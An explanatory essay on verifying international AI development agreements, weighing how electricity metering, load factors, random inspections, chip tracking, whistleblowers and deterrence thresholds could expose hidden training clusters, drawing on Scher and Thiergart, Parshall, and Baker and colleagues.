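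In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one with 100,000. They argued that a government could easily afford this even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, which they thought was probably too little to reveal the site. They also noted that AI chips were doing about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. At that rate, each site would need only about 2.3 megawatts for the same work after two years.

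In Parshall's simulation, an owner who split training across small sites would need 131 sites of 16 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in two years, only 6 percent more than if splitting caused no loss of efficiency. Limited memory would be a bigger obstacle, because each site has to hold the whole model. The MIRI draft treaty allows an unregistered cluster at most 1,280 gigabytes of memory. To get equally good results within that limit, an owner would have to train a smaller model on more data, which would raise the number of sites to 298. For 10²⁷ operations, the limit would raise the number from 1,313 to 33,838.

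If the simulation is right, limiting memory would hinder a large split run much more than limiting chips alone. But nobody knows how much splitting actually hurts training at the scale of the largest models, and a government might be able to modify its hardware to add memory.

### Looking for 26 kilowatts

Even 16 chips would use enough electricity to stand out in any home. Parshall estimates that the servers would draw about 16 kilowatts and cooling would add 60 percent, for a total of about 26 kilowatts at the meter. That is about the average combined use of 20 American households, and it could take up half or more of the capacity of the transformer that serves a group of houses.

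Businesses are harder to search. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. But most of them use much less power at night, while chips in a training run work around the clock. Utilities can measure this with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, and a standalone AI site would be close to 1. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,100 to check. But the sample was not representative, and a national model of American buildings gives a far smaller number. An owner could run the chips only half the time to look more like an ordinary business, but would then need twice as many for the same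 work.

Monitors could also look for the moment when a site switches on. Parshall tested this on measurements from a university campus. At night, a jump of 26 kilowatts was seven to eight times the background noise on a meter carrying about one megawatt. During the day, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, which would hide a jump of that size. False alarms are also a serious problem, because the United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, and one false alarm per line per day would produce about six million a month. Looking for steady consumption seems much more practical.

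### Stolen power in British Columbia

Utilities have already hunted for hidden loads of about this size. BC Hydro, which supplies most of British Columbia, estimated that by about 2011 cannabis growers were stealing 850 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 1.6 percent of its sales. Parshall estimates from police records that a typical grower used 20 to 32 kilowatts for lighting. At that rate, the stolen power would have supplied 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or fewer if fans and cooling also used a lot of power. BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year in the late 2000s.

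The utility then gave its customers smart meters, and by December 2015 it was also measuring power at 9,116 points on its own network. It could subtract the power that customers' meters recorded from the power that a line had supplied. It sent investigators to places where more power was missing than normal losses would explain. BC Hydro says that theft fell by more than 80 percent.

Comparing supply with metered use explains only part of the decline in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro did not introduce the comparison across its lines until 2015. Most of the earlier decline came from smart meters and other analysis. (Parshall says that AI wrote the appendices with these details, but they cite the utility's own filings.) The method also finds only power that nobody pays for, so it would miss an AI company that paid its electricity bill.

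China's experience with cryptocurrency is less encouraging. In the summer of 2021, Chinese authorities began closing cryptocurrency mines, which, like AI data centers, run specialized chips around the clock. That September the government ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. Cambridge researchers estimated that China still had 22 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining that month, though their August data had shown almost none. The crackdown was only months old, but a government with enormous control over its power grid had clearly failed to find many of the miners.

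### Behind somebody else's meter

A small AI site that shares a meter with a larger business is much harder to find. Parshall again assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, and estimates that 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips. Meter data can narrow the search to those sites, but inspectors then have to visit them.

They don't need to visit them all. Suppose S of N possible hosts contain chips, inspectors choose hosts at random, and a visit to the right host succeeds with probability d. To have a probability c of finding at least one hidden site, the inspectors need about

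N × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/S)) ÷ d

visits. With 131 sites among 235,000 hosts, a 95 percent chance of success takes about 5,300 visits over two years if every visit to the right host succeeds. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

| Hidden run | Sites of 16 chips | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
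| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

Large runs are easier to catch because the owner has to hide more sites, and finding any one of them exposes the plan. The table assumes that inspectors know how large the sites are. If they don't, catching a run of 10²⁶ operations requires 6,748 visits a year.

The risk is that dangerous models will come to need less compute. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, roughly today's rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations now will take 10²⁵ in a little over four years. The number of inspection visits needed each year would then rise from 267 to about 24,000. Parshall assumes that efficiency would improve by only 50 percent a year under a treaty, in which case the same change would take more than eleven years. A treaty that slows research would therefore keep inspections useful for longer.

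All of this assumes the chips get their power from the grid and nobody has falsified the meter readings. A government can often rely on both when looking for a cheating company at home, but not when monitoring a rival, which may control the utility and alter the records. Scher and Thiergart also point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a split training run, though not easily.

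Private power supplies also leave traces. Gas turbines give off heat and exhaust, and people can count the turbines from a plane, as they did at xAI's first site in Memphis. If a factory diverted electricity from its own power plant, it would have to cut production or sell less power to the grid. Parshall notes that outsiders keep records of both.

### Following the chips

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. They argue that a state could probably hide 5,000 chips once it had them, but that only a few companies can make the chips. Tracking is also less intrusive. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI, so inspecting every large data center would mean entering many that had nothing to do with the agreement, including some that ran classified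 government networks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes six largely separate ways to verify an agreement, using security features in the chips, devices attached to them, and people. It treats satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a capable state could evade them. To uncover hidden clusters, inspectors would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

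Sampling works well because the number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing. Suppose a registry lists all 20.2 million AI chips and an owner has secretly moved 10,000 of them. Only one chip in 2,020 is missing, yet asking to see about 6,050 chips at random would give a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one missing chip. This works only if owners cannot show one chip in place of another, so Baker and colleagues suggest identification numbers that are hard to copy.

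Smuggling is the most obvious weakness. A chip that disappears before anyone registers it will never appear in a sample, and inspectors may not know it exists. Scher and Thiergart think export controls would help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, leaving fewer governments to monitor. But they also give buyers in the excluded countries a reason to pay smugglers, so the new American limits on China could make chips both more concentrated and harder to account for.

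Factory records also do little to locate the millions of chips already sold. If tracking kept all new chips out of a hidden stockpile, the stockpile could not grow, and inspectors would have to search for it only once. But its owner could do more with it each year as the compute needed for a given AI capability fell. Eventually, a violator might be able to use consumer graphics cards, which would be extremely hard to track. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defenses, and do not expect it to prevent dangerous uses of a fixed amount of compute forever.

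Scher and Thiergart also propose monitoring data centers. Tracking shows where chips are supposed to be, and a search can find chips that are somewhere else.

### People who know

A hidden site also needs people to build it, maintain it and write its software. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people in OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's credits for Gemini. The researchers suggest rewards for whistleblowers, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings between inspectors and staff. Governments could introduce these measures quickly because they need little new technology.

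If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 94 percent for a team of 287 and 26 percent for a team of 30. But colleagues who share the same loyalties and fear the same punishment do not decide independently. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden until a defector revealed it in 1989. A modern project could also need far fewer people if AI did most of the research.

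Tips are still valuable when technical methods work poorly. In 2013, five British electricity suppliers reported that only 8 percent of their leads on stolen power came from data analysis, compared with 26 percent from meter readers and 24 percent from tip-offs, the police and other sources, according to Parshall. Hiding from satellites can also create more witnesses. Baker and colleagues note that an owner who builds underground or underwater will need more contractors, any of whom could talk.

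### What each signal costs to fake

| Signal | What the owner must do to defeat it | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| The building's appearance | Use an ordinary industrial building | Small sites and sites inside larger plants |
| Heat | Release it where other heat masks it | Sites beside furnaces, refineries or power plants |
| Grid power | Find a large host, build a private supply or falsify the readings | States that control their utilities |
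| Chip production records | Corrupt a manufacturer or divert deliveries | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Inspections | Move or disguise the equipment before a visit, or refuse entry | Sites that inspectors have no reason to visit |
| Whistleblowers | Keep everyone silent for years | Small, loyal teams |

Appearance is the cheapest signal to fake, since a plain warehouse may cost less than a purpose-built data center. Heat and power are the next cheapest to fake. An owner cannot eliminate either, but can mix them with someone else's, which requires a host and more accomplices.

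For new chips, production records are probably the hardest signal to fake, because the chips' owner would need help from companies it doesn't control. That advantage would disappear if the state breaking the agreement made its own AI chips and could falsify the factory's records. Inspectors would then have to work inside the factory.

Inspections and whistleblowers are harder to rank. Inspectors are hard to fool if they search thoroughly and arrive without warning, as Iraq learned at Fallujah, but they can't search a site they don't know about. Whistleblowers can reveal a site that no sensor would find, but a monitor can't count on one coming forward.

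Combining several signals helps most when no single trick can defeat them all. Putting a data center inside a steel mill may hide the building, its heat and its power use at once, so those three signals are not fully independent. Chip records and whistleblowers add more, because the mill does not hide a missing chip delivery or stop a technician from talking.

### When cheating does not pay

A monitor doesn't need to find every hidden site if the risk of getting caught is enough to discourage owners from building one. Parshall uses a condition from the mathematics of arms inspections. Cheating is unattractive when

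chance of getting caught × penalty > chance of escape × gain

If P is the chance of getting caught, this is the same as

P > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the penalty is as large as the gain, any chance of detection above 50 percent is enough to deter the owner. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be above 90 percent. The 95 percent goal in the inspection table would deter an owner who valued success at up to 19 times the penalty. Raising the goal to 99 percent would deter an owner who valued success at up to 99 times the penalty, but it would increase the number of visits from 6,748 to 9,780 a year for a run of 10²⁶ operations when inspectors don't know how large the sites are.

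Deterrence depends on the owner's own estimates of the gain from hiding compute and the chance of getting caught. A government that expects a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage may value that advantage so highly that no realistic inspection system would deter it. An owner may also underestimate the chance of getting caught, particularly if inspectors have never publicly caught anyone.

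Penalties have to be believable too. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and even military attacks as possible responses, but governments may hesitate to use them when the evidence is uncertain. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then conducting a focused investigation and, if doubts remain, temporarily shutting down the chips in question.

The condition also assumes that an owner who gets caught loses the gain. But a finished model is a set of files, which the owner may copy elsewhere before inspectors arrive. In that case, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed the whole gain. With a 95 percent chance of getting caught, a penalty of just over 5 percent of the gain is enough if inspectors arrive in time to stop the run, but it must be twenty times as large if the owner has already copied the model.
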